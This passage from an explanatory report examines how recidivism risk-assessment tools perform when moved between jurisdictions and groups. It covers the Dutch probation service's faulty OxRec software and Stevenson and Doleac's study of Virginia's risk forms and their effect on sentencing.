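|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 0.76 | 0.69 | 0.71 | 0.75 |
| Women | 0.73 | 0.64 | 0.68 | 0.74 |

Moving the tool to Tennessee lowered its AUC by 0.07 for men and 0.09 for women, and refitting recovered nearly all of the loss. The worst result was for drug felonies among women, where the AUC fell from 0.73 to 0.58 and returned to 0.72 after refitting. The substitute sample recovered between a quarter and a half of the loss before Tennessee had any outcome data, which makes it a useful stopgap.

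The refitted figures may slightly overstate how well the local tool performs. Hamilton and colleagues built and tested the last version on the same group of people, repeatedly building it on nine tenths of them and testing it on the remaining tenth. This guards against the most basic overfitting but can't show how well the tool will perform on people sentenced later. They also changed how some answers were coded, so better weights explain only part of the improvement.

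The Ohio Risk Assessment System, a family of tools for courts and corrections, also predicted less accurately outside its home state, though this evidence lacks the local comparison. Hamilton and colleagues report that its community supervision form had an AUC of 0.70 among the 678 Ohio probationers used to build it. The AUC was 0.59 in Indiana, which adopted the form unchanged, and 0.66 in Texas, which changed some questions and added others to suit its larger Hispanic population. Some of the drop would probably have appeared even in a second Ohio sample.

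### One questionnaire in several countries

The Level of Service tools have spread most widely, so they offer the best chance to compare countries. *Thirty Years of Research on the Level of Service Scales* (Olver, Stockdale and Wormith, 2014) is a meta-analysis of these tools. According to Hamilton and colleagues, it found an average AUC for general recidivism of 0.69 in Canada and 0.61 in the United States. For violent recidivism, the averages were 0.65 and 0.56. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, so the score gives American judges little help in identifying violent reoffenders.

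Researchers disagree about why the tool performed worse in the United States. Olver and colleagues suggested that American staff were less well trained and scored the tool less reliably, and that American records were scattered. If missing records are the reason, the tool may rank Americans better than the studies show. Hamilton and colleagues reply that this ignores differences in people, laws and policing, which would make the same answers less informative however well staff recorded them.

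Both sides have an interest in the answer, since Wormith co-developed the LS/CMI, one of the tools in the meta-analysis, and Hamilton's group developed a competing tool. Developers' involvement might also explain part of the Canadian advantage. The 2022 review found higher AUCs in developers' own studies generally, and Wormith was the lead author of the largest Canadian study it included.

Andrews, Bonta and colleagues (2011) acknowledged in *Sources of Variability in Estimates of Predictive Validity* that results for these tools varied significantly from study to study. Andrews and Bonta created the LSI-R, so both supporters and critics of the tools accept that results vary.

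A later meta-analysis put more weight on place. *The Contours of Assessment* (Campagna, Hsieh and Campbell, 2019) found that results varied significantly less after accounting for nation, age and gender. The data covered 130,515 adults in countries including the United States, Canada and Australia, according to a summary by Portland State University, where one of the researchers worked. The summary also lists as a finding that tailoring tools to a jurisdiction can improve their accuracy. The statistical adjustment links some of the variation to differences between countries and between groups of offenders, but this is limited evidence for tailoring, because countries differ in record-keeping and staff training as well as in who reoffends and why. The Tennessee comparison is better evidence because it scored the same people with both imported and local weights.

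### Indigenous people in Canada and New Zealand

A tool can also fail to transfer between groups within one country. Developers have built and tested many tools mainly on white offenders, and courts and prisons have used them on Indigenous people. Canada's Supreme Court considered this practice in *Ewert v. Canada*. In 2014, a court in Western Australia gave the Static-99 little weight in an Indigenous man's case because nobody had validated it on Indigenous people.

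Coulter, Lloyd and Serin (2023), in *Psychometric Properties of a Risk Tool Across Indigenous Māori and European Samples*, review the Canadian and Australian research and conclude that tools generally rank Indigenous people by risk less accurately than white people. However, Olver and colleagues found no difference in how accurately the Level of Service tools ranked Indigenous and non-minority Canadians for general recidivism. Another meta-analysis found that the Static-2002 ranked Indigenous men less accurately than other men, but that the Static-99 and Static-99R ranked both groups with similar accuracy.

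Fewer studies have examined calibration. Among people with equally low scores on Ontario's version of the Level of Service questionnaire, Indigenous people reoffended more often than non-Indigenous people. With the Static-99R and a related scale, researchers found that high-risk Indigenous men in Canada reoffended sexually at about the published rates, while comparable white men did so at significantly lower rates. A tool may therefore overstate risk for the majority even when it is about right for the minority.

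The New Zealand study by Coulter and colleagues is larger than most and assesses ranking and calibration separately. It examines the Dynamic Risk Assessment for Offender Re-entry (DRAOR), a 19-item form that a Canadian-based team designed and that probation staff use to manage people in the community. Staff rate slow-changing problems such as impulsiveness, fast-changing ones such as drug use or unemployment, and strengths such as social support. The researchers compared scores with later convictions for 1,812 Māori and 1,211 New Zealanders of European descent.

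The form ranked people by risk about equally well among Māori and Europeans, though not very accurately. Its c-index, which is read like an AUC but allows for unequal follow-up, was about 0.60. Each extra point for slow-changing problems was associated with a reconviction rate about 14% higher, and this association did not differ detectably between the two groups.

Calibration, however, differed between Māori and Europeans. Of the 372 people the researchers could follow for a full two years, 51% of the Māori and 36% of the Europeans had a new conviction. A gap remained among people with the same score, so differences in scores could not fully explain it. At 6 points for slow-changing problems, the estimated reconviction rate was 49% for Māori and 38% for Europeans. Across all scores on the three parts of the form, the gap was between 8 and 13 percentage points.

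These estimates are less precise than they look. They come from smooth curves fitted to the data, because many scores had only a handful of people each, and the confidence interval for a typical gap ran from about 1 to 22 points. But official figures for 2010 to 2020 also show higher reconviction rates among Māori released from prison, so the direction of the gap is probably right.

The same score may also mean different things for the two groups. Staff appeared to rate 15 of the 19 items the same way for both. On the other four, Māori and Europeans with the same underlying level of problems tended to get different ratings. For example, staff more readily recorded a definite problem with "sense of entitlement" for Māori and a possible problem with negative mood for Europeans. Coulter and colleagues suggest cultural misunderstanding as one explanation, since most staff were not Māori, but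 they had no second set of ratings to check this against.

Correcting the predictions with a single local figure would still leave errors for both groups. For people with a score of 6, that figure would be about 44%, which is 6 percentage points too high for Europeans and 5 too low for Māori. Separate figures would fit the data better, but officials would then assign a Māori person a higher risk than a European with identical answers. They also wouldn't know whether the difference came from behaviour or from policing and prosecution. Coulter and colleagues describe it as greater "continued justice contact" among Māori.

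When two groups reoffend at different rates, an imperfect tool can't be calibrated for both and also have the same false positive and false negative rates in each. If officials use a calibrated tool's unadjusted predictions with one cutoff, they will usually label a larger share of non-reoffenders as high-risk in the group that reoffends more. Officials can use local data to measure how common these errors are, but choosing between them is a decision about fairness.

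### General or local tools

One argument for a general tool is that it can draw on more data than a local one. The developers of the Public Safety Assessment used 1.5 million cases from about 300 American jurisdictions, far more than any county could collect. Large samples matter most for rare outcomes such as violent reoffending. The main predictors are also much the same in most places, usually age and some count of past offences, even if the best weights differ. A general tool is also ready at once, which helps under a deadline like Tennessee's.

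Wang and colleagues' results support this case more than their conclusion suggests. In Kentucky, their best local model had an AUC of 0.759 for two-year recidivism, compared with 0.711 for the PSA. That model could use many more facts and combine them in complicated ways, while the PSA's score for new arrests adds up points for seven. Their own short points form is a fairer comparison, and its AUC was 0.708. Over six months, which is closer to the period for which courts use the PSA, the short form had an AUC of 0.737 and the PSA 0.718. In Broward, the short form's AUC was higher than the PSA's by about 0.02 over two years and 0.01 over six months. These bail-stage figures suggest that a simple local form ranks people by risk little better than a simple general one, and that much of the advantage of the best local models comes from their complexity.

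The case for local tools is strongest where the imported tool comes from a single, different place. In Tennessee, refitting a tool from Washington raised the average AUC by 0.06 for men and 0.10 for women over the original weights. Washington's corrections department had also imported a tool, the LSI-R, after a legislative mandate in 1999. It found that the LSI-R performed poorly on local offenders and built its own tool. A local tool can also use the local definition of recidivism and leave out questions that staff can't answer reliably.

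Moving a tool to a new jurisdiction can affect the accuracy of its risk estimates as well as its ranking of defendants. A loss of 0.05 in AUC changes the order of some defendants, but the larger Static-99 study implies that a court could be given a risk estimate nearly twice the true risk. Recalibration can reduce that error without changing the tool's weights. Wang and colleagues suggest a compromise, fine-tuning a general model on a small amount of local data, but they did not test it.

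A recalibrated general tool is probably enough for a small county, while a state with tens of thousands of cases a year has more reason to use local weights. Either way, officials can test the candidate tools before any judge sees a score. Fazel and colleagues recommend an independent validation whenever a jurisdiction introduces a tool. The most useful validation would score the same past offenders with the imported tool and a simple local form, then report each tool's AUC and the actual reoffending rate at each score, separately for the main groups who come before the court.

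## What happened when the Netherlands adopted a tool built on Swedish prisoners?

In 2018 the Dutch probation service began using OxRec, the online calculator from Oxford, in its advice to prosecutors and judges. The tool's weights came from data on Swedish prisoners. Its developers had tested it on Dutch offenders, found the predictions too high and corrected the formulas, which is more than many jurisdictions do before adopting a tool. But the service's software applied the corrected formulas wrongly for more than seven years.

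### From Swedish registers to Dutch courts

The Oxford team built OxRec from national registers, using 37,100 people who left Swedish prisons in the 2000s. They used Cox regression, a form of survival analysis, to find which facts predicted a new conviction for violence, and kept fifteen. These cover violent offending and time in prison, personal circumstances (such as age, sex, immigrant background, work, income and neighbourhood), and alcohol, drug and mental health problems. The team published every weight. The formula, as Beaudry, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction of violent reoffending in people released from prison in England*, give it, is

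risk = 1 − S^exp(sum of the person's weights)

Here S is the share of people with weights adding up to zero who would not reoffend during the period. For violent reoffending within two years in Sweden, S is 0.6775, so a man with that total has a risk of about 32%. Adding drug misuse, which has a weight of 0.4117, brings his risk to 44%.

Before adopting OxRec, the Dutch service asked its developers to test it on local data. Using assessments from 2011 and 2012, they tracked reoffending over two years among 9,072 people released from prison and 6,329 people on probation. The Dutch prisoners were more likely than the Swedish ones to use drugs (30% against 23%) and to have an earlier conviction for violence (67% against 53%), but less likely to commit any new offence within two years (44% against 59%). OxRec therefore predicted too many offences, especially among people on probation. Its AUC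 for violent reoffending by prisoners was 0.68, compared with 0.75 in Sweden.

The developers recalibrated the tool separately for prisoners and non-prisoners. They kept the Swedish weights but rescaled their sum and lowered the baseline risk. Predicted and actual totals then agreed. They also chose new cutoffs after seeing the Dutch results, because the original ones no longer divided people usefully. For general recidivism (any new offence), a risk below 30% is low and one above 50% is high. For violent recidivism, the cutoffs are 10% and 30%.

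Three organisations make up the Dutch probation service. Their staff write reports on suspects and convicted people, and recommend conditions such as treatment or a ban from certain areas. Staff had to complete OxRec for every report, about 44,000 times a year, and the result appeared in the report that went to the prosecutor or the court.

### What recalibration left unrepaired

In February 2026 the Dutch justice inspectorate (Inspectie Justitie en Veiligheid) criticized this practice in its report *Risicovol algoritmegebruik* ("Risky use of algorithms"). One criticism was that the tool did not fit the people it scored. The weights came from data on prisoners from 16 to 24 years earlier, but the service also used them for people who had never been in prison and for suspects who had not yet been convicted. Staff also defined 11 of the 13 remaining facts differently from the Swedish researchers.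 For example, the researchers defined having a job as doing at least four hours of paid work a month, while Dutch staff also counted volunteering and caring for one's children.

The developers could have refitted the weights to Dutch outcomes. About 1,450 of the released prisoners in their test reoffended violently, which is more than enough to re-estimate fifteen or fewer weights. They decided against refitting because they wanted to test an existing tool and considered the recalibrated version adequate, so nobody knows how much accuracy a Dutch version would have gained. In Tennessee, refitting recovered nearly all of the lost accuracy.

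The Dutch version also left out two of the original inputs. The service dropped immigrant background because using it would discriminate by ethnicity, and gave everyone 30.75% of its weight, the share of Swedish prisoners with such a background. The Dutch data contained nothing on severe mental illness such as psychosis, so the tool scored everyone as not having it. These fixed values do little harm when researchers check totals for a whole group, but they cause errors for individuals. Someone with psychosis gets a score that is too low. For violent reoffending this error is small, since severe mental illness raises a risk of 30% to only about 32% in the Swedish formula. Refitting the other weights without the missing inputs would be sounder.

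### Three faults in the software

The service had also programmed the formulas incorrectly, so the scores would have been wrong even if the tool had been suitable. The Inspectorate found three faults in the source code, all present since 2018.

The most serious error was that the programmers had swapped the formulas for prisoners and non-prisoners. Prisoners reoffend more often, so their formula starts from a higher baseline. The swap therefore made scores too low for prisoners and too high for non-prisoners. According to EenVandaag's *Hoe werken tijdens celstraf ervoor zorgt dat gevangenen later minder snel opnieuw de fout ingaan* (2026), nearly half of former prisoners in the Netherlands come into contact with the justice system again within two years, compared with about 34% of people given community service or probation supervision. Part of that gap reflects prisoners' longer criminal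 records.

The software also treated anyone detained for less than six months as a non-prisoner. Because the prisoner and non-prisoner formulas were swapped, it happened to score these people with the correct one, the prisoner formula. If the service had corrected only the swap, their scores would have become wrong.

The third fault was an incorrect weight for drug misuse in the general recidivism formula. The software used 0.512 instead of 0.571, which made drug users' scores slightly too low. By itself, this error would turn a correct risk of 50% into roughly 48%.

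To estimate the combined effect, the Inspectorate generated every possible combination of answers, more than 2.9 million. It calculated the risk for each one twice, once with the published formulas and the Dutch recalibration, and once as the service's software did. It then compared the resulting risk categories.

| Category given by the service's software | General recidivism | Violent recidivism |
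|---|---|---|
| Correct | 78.8% | 94.2% |
| Too low | 14.4% | 4.2% |
| Too high | 6.7% | 1.7% |

The government repeated the totals, 21% and 6%, in its written answers to parliament, *Vragen van het lid Struijs (50PLUS) aan de Staatssecretaris van Justitie en Veiligheid* (Struijs and Van Bruggen, 2026). For general recidivism, the software underestimated the risk in 75% of combinations, by an average of 4.9 percentage points, and overestimated it in the rest, by an average of 6.2 points. Some errors exceeded 15 points. Errors for violent recidivism averaged about one point because the two swapped formulas differ less for that outcome.

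These percentages are shares of possible combinations of answers, so the share of real people placed in the wrong category may be quite different. The simulation gave rare combinations as much weight as common ones, even though only 1% of the Swedish prisoners had a high income and 3% had a severe mental disorder. It also counted the omission of immigrant background as an error, although the service had deliberately left it out. Metro's *Algoritme schatte de kans dat veroordeelden opnieuw de fout ingaan, vaak te laag in* (2026) reported that about a quarter of the service's advice may have contained a wrong risk assessment, which is more than the simulation can show.

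For the same reason, it is uncertain whether overestimates or underestimates were more common. The swap lowered scores for people detained for six months or more and raised them for people outside prison. Three of the four detention lengths on the form are six months or longer, so long detention is probably more common in the simulation than in the real caseload. Overestimates may therefore have been more common in practice than in the table. The service could probably find out by rescoring the cases it has on file.

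### No checks after 2018

The service had no procedure for catching either the poor fit or the software faults. It commissioned the one validation before adopting OxRec and never repeated it. Nobody had overall responsibility for the tool, and knowledge about it was scattered across the three organisations. Staff often do not learn whether the people they assess go on to reoffend, so they had little chance of noticing a pattern of errors. But the formulas were public, so a programmer could have exposed the swap by entering a few test cases and comparing the software's results with hand calculations.

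A repeat validation might not have revealed the swap. The formulas for prisoners and non-prisoners differ only in their recalibration, so using the wrong one would have left the AUC among prisoners with long terms almost unchanged. Comparing the total number of predicted and actual offences might also not have revealed it, because overestimates for people outside prison would partly offset underestimates for prisoners. An analyst would have had to check calibration in each group separately to detect the swap.

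The accuracy figures from the Dutch validation were poor evidence about the scores that courts received, because they were based on correctly calculated scores, which the service's software never produced.

### How much staff relied on the score

Staff were supposed to use OxRec to check their own judgement. A probation worker gathered information on matters such as housing, work, debts, addiction and attitude, and then completed OxRec. The software displayed the result and immediately asked for the worker's final assessment. It also automatically copied the percentage and category into the report. Workers could depart from the category but had to give reasons.

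In 2023 and 2024 the worker's final assessment matched OxRec's category in 78% of cases. Workers might have reached the same category without the score, so this figure doesn't measure how often it changed their minds. The Inspectorate cites stronger evidence from researchers at VU, a university in Amsterdam. They found that the OxRec score and the person's criminal record had the most influence on the final assessment of general recidivism, although they did not consider the score decisive. For violent recidivism, OxRec was the strongest factor.

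The service's training encouraged staff to rely on the tool. An internal podcast told them not to push OxRec aside, because their own judgement was no more reliable than tossing a coin. OxRec's AUC in the Dutch validation was 0.68, which is in a range the Inspectorate labels "limited". For cases where the tool gave a low risk but the worker thought it was medium, the podcast suggested checking whether the percentage was within a point or two of the cutoff and adjusting the professional judgement accordingly. Such a small distance from the cutoff meant little, because the software had errors of about five points.

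The Inspectorate interviewed five probation workers. Some said that OxRec counted as much as their own assessment, gave them less to think through and justify, and could decide a doubtful case. Others said they still had to explain their assessment in full and could depart from the score. Five interviews are too few to show which view was more common. Whatever their view, workers could not easily have spotted a questionable score, because the software did not show them how much each fact had contributed.

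Judges also saw the scores. The Inspectorate found 97 published Dutch judgments that mention an OxRec estimate, all for general recidivism. The total is probably higher, because courts publish only some of their judgments. A mention does not show that the score affected the sentence.

Nobody has studied whether the faulty scores changed any sentences. Van Bruggen, the state secretary responsible for probation, said in the answers to Struijs that it was impossible to establish afterwards whether staff would have given different advice, let alone whether courts would have decided differently. Coenradie separately asked whether anyone had demonstrably received an unjustly heavier punishment because of an algorithm's estimate, and Van Bruggen answered no in *Vragen van het lid Coenradie (JA21) aan de Staatssecretaris van Justitie en Veiligheid* (Coenradie and Van Bruggen, 2026). That is weak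 reassurance, since the government itself says nobody can reconstruct how the faults affected a case.

### The tools for sexual offences

For men suspected or convicted of sexual offences, Dutch probation staff also use three points-based scales from North America. The Static-99R scores mostly fixed facts, such as age and previous convictions. The STABLE-2007 covers problems that change slowly, such as impulsiveness and hostility towards women, and the ACUTE-2007 covers those that can change quickly, such as access to potential victims. In 2023 and 2024, staff used the Static-99R about 1,500 times a year, the STABLE-2007 about 1,100 times and the ACUTE-2007 about 400 times. Their final assessment matched the scales' result in 82% of cases, slightly more often than with OxRec.

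The Inspectorate found no errors in how the software calculated these scores, but there is less local evidence for them than for OxRec. Researchers have tested only one of them, the Static-99R, on Dutch men, using data from 1995 to 2002. Its AUC was 0.74. They did not examine calibration, which is a serious omission because the Static-99 predicted nearly twice as many offences as police recorded in the American study.

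The labels can also mislead because "high" means something different on each form. A man counts as high-risk on the Static-99R from a predicted risk of 19.6%, whereas on OxRec a 20% risk is medium for violent recidivism and low for general recidivism. A lower cutoff may be reasonable for sexual reoffending, which is rarer than reoffending in general. But the software shows staff no percentage for the sexual-offence scales, so they may not realise that the cutoffs differ.

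### The pause

The Inspectorate told the service about its first findings in July 2025, and the service stopped using OxRec on 12 February 2026, the day the report came out. Van Bruggen defended the delay, saying staff needed new working arrangements first. At the usual rate, staff would have used the tool about 25,000 more times in those seven months, although the service had begun work on the software by then. Jessica Westerik, a director at one of the three organisations, spoke for all three when she called the conclusions "confronting" but valuable, according to ANP's *Reclassering pauzeert gebruik algoritme na kritiek Inspectie J&V*.

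Probation staff still assess the risk of reoffending during the pause. They use the same structured method without OxRec, and the service checks the quality of assessments, for example by having a second person review them, according to the Ministerie van Justitie en Veiligheid's *Beslisnota beleidsreactie rapport Risicovol algoritmegebruik* (2026). The service intends to resume using OxRec only after making all the improvements. The Inspectorate's recommendations include verifying the software, validating the tool regularly on the people it is used for, retraining it periodically and putting someone in charge of it.

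The service must also decide what to do about neighbourhood score and income, which may act as stand-ins for ethnicity. In 2020 it had defended the neighbourhood score on the grounds that the score shifted predictions by only 0 to 2% on average. The Inspectorate countered that if the effect is so small, the score probably adds little accuracy, and accuracy is the main reason for keeping it. Van Bruggen told Coenradie that leaving out predictive facts could make estimates less realistic, and that the service would remove them only if they led to unjustified discrimination.

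Metro reported that the Inspectorate would check progress every six months. In March 2026 the government said it expected to update parliament that autumn. It gave no date for OxRec's return, and the tool appears to have remained out of use.

### Tests in England and Tajikistan

OxRec was wrong in the opposite direction in England, where its predictions were far too low. Beaudry and colleagues followed 1,770 people released from prison into the area of Thames Valley Police, around Oxford and Reading, between April 2017 and March 2018. Within two years, 43% had a new violent offence on record, twice the Swedish rate of 21%. The researchers report the size of OxRec's error inconsistently, giving a ratio of actual to predicted offences of about 1.7 in one place and an actual risk two to three times the prediction in another.

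Much of the gap came from differing definitions of reoffending. The Swedish researchers counted only convictions, while the English study also counted people whom police suspected of a violent offence. Official reoffending rates in the two countries are similar, so the original formula might have needed much less correction if both studies had counted only convictions. Recalibration brought the predictions into line with the English data, but the new percentages estimate the chance of a conviction or a police suspicion. A judge who took them as chances of conviction would overestimate the risk.

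The tool's ranking of people by risk held up better, with an AUC of 0.71. Beaudry and colleagues concluded that the predictors had similar effects in both countries and kept the original weights. But their recalibrated two-year formula multiplies the sum of the weights by 0.54, so each predictor counts about half as much as in Sweden. Poorer data may be one reason, since the researchers had no information on education, income or severe mental illness and relied on police warnings to identify drug, alcohol and mental health problems. At a cutoff of 40%, the updated tool flagged 77% of those who reoffended and 46% of those who did not.

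OxRec also had an AUC of 0.70 in Tajikistan, a much poorer country, again without new weights. So the tool ranks people with moderate accuracy in very different places, but its percentages needed correcting in both the Netherlands and England. The English study found similar AUCs for OxRec and a local tool, the OASys Violence Predictor (0.71 and 0.72), but the local tool's figure came from earlier research on different people. Some of OxRec's creators took part in the Dutch, English and Tajik tests.

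A larger English study is under way. *External validation of a risk assessment tool (OxRec) of violent reoffending* (Dickson, Short and colleagues, 2026) describes plans to test the tool on people released between 2008 and 2021, using a definition of violent reoffending closer to the Swedish one. The researchers will also use education records to test whether facts such as exclusion from school improve the predictions. The published summary contains no results, and one of OxRec's developers is again among the researchers.

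## Did risk scores change sentences in Virginia?

The effect of risk scores on sentences is much easier to test in Virginia than in the Netherlands, where nobody can establish whether the faulty scores changed anyone's sentence. Virginia's risk forms have fixed cutoffs and known starting dates, and the state has kept data on every felony sentence since 1995. Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac used these records to study what happened after courts began using the forms. Judges responded to the scores, but incarceration did not fall and, as far as anyone can tell, neither did reoffending.

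Stevenson and Doleac first reported their results in a 2019 working paper on both of Virginia's tools, one for drug and property offenders and one for sex offenders. In their 2024 article, they revised their estimates for the drug and property tool but reached similar conclusions. They moved the sex-offender results to a separate article.

### How the scores entered the guidelines

Virginia's 25% target for diverting nonviolent offenders from prison dates from 1994, when the legislature abolished parole, lengthened sentences for violent crime and needed to free prison beds. After a pilot in six judicial circuits, the Virginia Criminal Sentencing Commission introduced a revised risk assessment form for nonviolent offenders statewide on 1 July 2002.

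The 2002 form used more personal facts than its successors. Besides age, offence and criminal record, it gave points for gender, employment and marital status. Being under 30 added 13 points, while five or more previous adult incarcerations added only 9. If a defendant scored below the cutoff, the official filling in the form ticked a box marked "Recommended for Alternative Punishment" on the cover sheet, beneath the ordinary recommended sentence. Judges could find the exact score on a later page, but no page gave a probability of reoffending.

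The Commission had introduced the sex-offender form a year earlier, on 1 July 2001. It used the records of 579 people convicted of felony sexual offences to build a form that predicts rearrest within five years for another sexual offence or any other crime against a person. The form covers age, education, work, criminal record, previous treatment and details of the offence, such as the offender's relationship to the victim. A high score raises the top of the recommended range and a low score leaves it unchanged, so in principle the form could only make sentences harsher, the reverse of the nonviolent form.

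A change in sentences after 2002 may reflect what prosecutors offered as well as what judges thought. About 10% of felony convictions come from trials without a jury and about 2% from jury trials. The rest are guilty pleas, often with a sentence that the prosecution and defence have already agreed on. Both sides can see the risk score while they negotiate.

### Defendants on either side of the cutoff

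A simple comparison of low-risk and high-risk defendants would be misleading, because people with low scores usually have shorter records and would get lighter sentences anyway. Stevenson and Doleac instead compared defendants just below the cutoff with those just above it, a method called regression discontinuity. A difference of a point or two reveals little about a person, but it can determine whether the judge sees a recommendation for diversion. In simplified form, their equation is

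sentence = α + β₁ × score + β₂ × above + β₃ × (score × above) + controls

The score is set to 0 at the cutoff, and "above" is 1 for defendants at or over the cutoff and 0 for the rest. β₁ and β₃ allow sentences to rise gradually with the score, at a different rate on each side. β₂ is the jump in sentences at the cutoff, which estimates the effect of losing the recommendation. The controls include the ordinary recommended sentence, age, offence and recent convictions.

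The method fails if officials adjust scores to move defendants they favour across the cutoff, because the people just below it would then differ from those just above it in other ways too. The researchers found no jump at the cutoff in age, race, gender, offence, recent convictions or recommended sentence. They could not learn much from the number of people at each score, because the form's points often add up to multiples of three and the distribution is uneven everywhere.

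In the 2019 paper, nonviolent defendants just below the cutoff were 6 percentage points less likely to go to jail or prison than those just above it, and their sentences were about 23% shorter. The 23% figure comes from a transformation that works like a logarithm but can handle sentences of zero, so it gives heavy weight to the difference between no jail and a short stay. Stevenson and Doleac's *Online Appendix* (2023) to the published article also reports the effect in months: losing the recommendation added 1.75 months to an average sentence of 10.7 months, or about 16%. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.2 to 3.3 months, so the form clearly had some effect at the cutoff, but the size of that effect is uncertain.

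Judges still rejected most of the form's recommendations for diversion. In the 2019 paper, they diverted 44% of the defendants whom the form recommended for diversion and 16% of those it did not. This 28-point gap is a poor measure of the form's influence, because judges would have diverted low-scoring defendants more often than high-scoring ones even without the form. The gap also cannot be compared directly with the 6-point effect at the cutoff, because diversion includes jail terms of up to twelve months for defendants who were facing prison.

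An effect confined to people near the cutoff would matter little for public safety. The researchers also wanted to know whether sentences changed for people with very high or very low scores. Defendants sentenced before July 2002 had no scores, so the researchers predicted them from other facts in the files. In the 2019 paper, sentences for the fifth of defendants with the highest predicted scores rose by about 10% relative to the middle fifth, and sentences for the lowest fifth fell by about 7%. Stevenson and Doleac later found that the overall link between predicted score and sentence was about a quarter stronger after adoption than before.

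### Incarceration and reoffending after adoption

Regression discontinuity can't show whether the state as a whole incarcerated fewer people, so Stevenson and Doleac used a method called difference-in-differences. They compared eligible defendants before and after adoption, and used ineligible defendants to account for other changes over the same years. Suppose the incarceration rate fell from 80% to 76% among eligible defendants and from 60% to 58% among ineligible ones. The 2-point fall among ineligible defendants estimates how much the rate among eligible defendants would have fallen without the form, so the form's estimated effect is the remaining 2 points.

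The calculation assumes that the two groups would otherwise have changed by the same amount. Their sentences and reoffending had followed similar trends before 2002, which supports the assumption, and the mix of eligible cases did not change noticeably afterwards. The estimates measure the policy's effect on everyone who appeared eligible. About 30% of these defendants never had a form completed, partly because the researchers defined eligibility slightly too broadly and partly because courts skipped the form. The effect on people who did get a score may therefore have been larger.

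Incarceration did not fall. In the raw figures for eligible defendants from a policy brief by Stevenson and Doleac (2018), the share in jail or prison went from 81% to 82%, and the share whom judges diverted went from 34% to 33%. Adjusted for changes among ineligible defendants, the estimated effect on incarceration in the 2023 appendix is an increase of 1 percentage point, with a confidence interval from about −0.7 to +2.7. The estimated effect on sentence length is an increase of 0.2 months. Neither estimate is distinguishable from zero.

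Defendants just below the cutoff received lighter sentences than those just above it, but total incarceration stayed the same, even though the form could only recommend leniency. Other defendants must therefore have received harsher sentences. Stevenson and Doleac infer that judges reacted when the box recommending leniency was left empty as well as when it was ticked. The legislature intended an empty box to mean "sentence as usual", but judges and prosecutors apparently took it as a sign of high risk.

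Shifting jail and prison time from low-risk to high-risk people could still have reduced crime. The researchers' main measure was new felony convictions within three years of sentencing. The three years included time behind bars, so the measure would capture any crime prevented by locking people up. The 2019 paper found a statistically significant increase of about 1 percentage point. In the 2023 appendix, the increase is 0.8 points and no longer significant, with a confidence interval from roughly −0.3 to +1.9. Stevenson (2024) wrote that the data "reject even small declines in recidivism", and the interval supports this because it excludes declines larger than about 0.3 points.

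An increase in reoffending looks doubtful, though there is some evidence for one. When the researchers counted new felony convictions over the three years after release, rather than after sentencing, they found an increase of 1.6 points. Taken alone, that result is unlikely to be due to chance, but it is one of many measures they tried, and new felony charges over the same period showed no clear change.

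### Young defendants and Black defendants

In the 2019 paper, among defendants facing prison with the same recommended sentence, white defendants were 11 percentage points more likely than Black defendants to be classed as low-risk on the nonviolent form, and older defendants were 15 points more likely than those under 23. The score included age but not race, and the racial gap came mainly from differences in previous incarcerations, employment, gender and marital status.

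Judges may already have been treating a high-scoring group harshly, so adopting the scores might not make its sentences harsher. Stevenson and Doleac made the before-and-after comparison separately for each group and then subtracted one result from the other. Adoption raised the probability of incarceration for defendants under 23 by about 4 percentage points relative to older defendants. In the 2023 appendix, the younger defendants' sentences, which had averaged 8.7 months, grew by about 0.9 months relative to those of older defendants.

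Racial disparities in sentences did not detectably change statewide. In the 2023 appendix, sentences for Black defendants grew by an estimated 0.6 months relative to those for white defendants (confidence interval −0.2 to +1.4 months). This rules out a large increase in the gap but not a moderate one.

The 2023 appendix shows that sentences still differed by age, race and gender among defendants with the same risk score, recommended sentence and judge. Defendants under 23 received sentences almost a quarter shorter than older defendants, and women received sentences about an eighth shorter than men. Black defendants received sentences about an eighth longer than other defendants. The gaps barely changed when the researchers added their own risk estimate, which used race as a predictor, to the comparison. Differences in recorded reoffending are therefore unlikely to explain the racial gap,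 although the files may omit other facts that judges knew.

The 2019 paper also reported results for the courts where the form seemed to matter most, those of judges whose jump at the cutoff was above the median. In these courts, adoption lengthened sentences for Black defendants by about 17% relative to white defendants. Part of the increase came from Black defendants' higher scores, and part from judges being lenient more often with high-scoring white defendants than with high-scoring Black ones. Reoffending did not fall in these courts either.

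That result is uncertain because each judge sees few defendants near the cutoff, so some judges must have landed in the responsive group by chance. The researchers hesitated to generalise from it. The 2023 appendix does not test the finding, and Stevenson summarised the revised paper as showing no impact on racial disparities. The finding is best treated as a reason to check for the same pattern elsewhere.

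### If judges had always followed the form

Stevenson and Doleac also simulated full compliance. They replaced the actual sentences of defendants who had a risk score with the sentences that the form implied, then repeated the before-and-after comparisons. Because the form does not specify exact sentences, they tried several rules. The table gives the results in percentage points. The last two columns show the change for each group relative to older or white defendants.

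| Sentencing rule | Incarceration rate, all eligible | Under 23, relative to older | Black, relative to white |
|---|---|---|---|
| No jail or prison for anyone low-risk | −19 | +12 | +3 |
| Low-risk: none if facing jail, 12 months' jail if facing prison | −7 | +8 | 0 |
| As in the row above, with average sentences for high-risk defendants | +5 | +11 | −2 |
| No jail or prison for anyone low-risk, with average sentences for high-risk defendants | −7 | +16 | +1 |
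| Actual sentences | +1 | +4 (2019) | −1 (2019) |

Full compliance would have cut incarceration under three of the four rules. The exception is probably an artefact of giving every high-risk defendant the average sentence for people with the same score and recommended range. Nearly all of them are then counted as serving some time, including those whom judges had released. The same problem would make the cut under the fourth rule look too small.

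Young defendants do worse under every rule because of the weight the form put on age. Judges softened that effect, holding the actual increase to 4 points. The results for race depend on the rule. The increase of 3 points under the first rule is on the edge of statistical significance, and the other three estimates are indistinguishable from zero. The effect on sentence length is clearer under the first rule, with sentences for Black defendants growing by about 18% relative to those for white defendants had it been followed. A racial gap in scores matters more when the sentences for low-risk and high-risk people differ more.

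The 2019 paper concentrated on these disparities. The abstract of the 2024 article gives equal weight to the benefit. In it, Stevenson and Doleac conclude that strict adherence would have meant less incarceration but longer sentences for young people. Neither version estimates how strict adherence would have affected crime, because that would require knowing how people in prison would have behaved outside it.

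### Why reoffending did not fall

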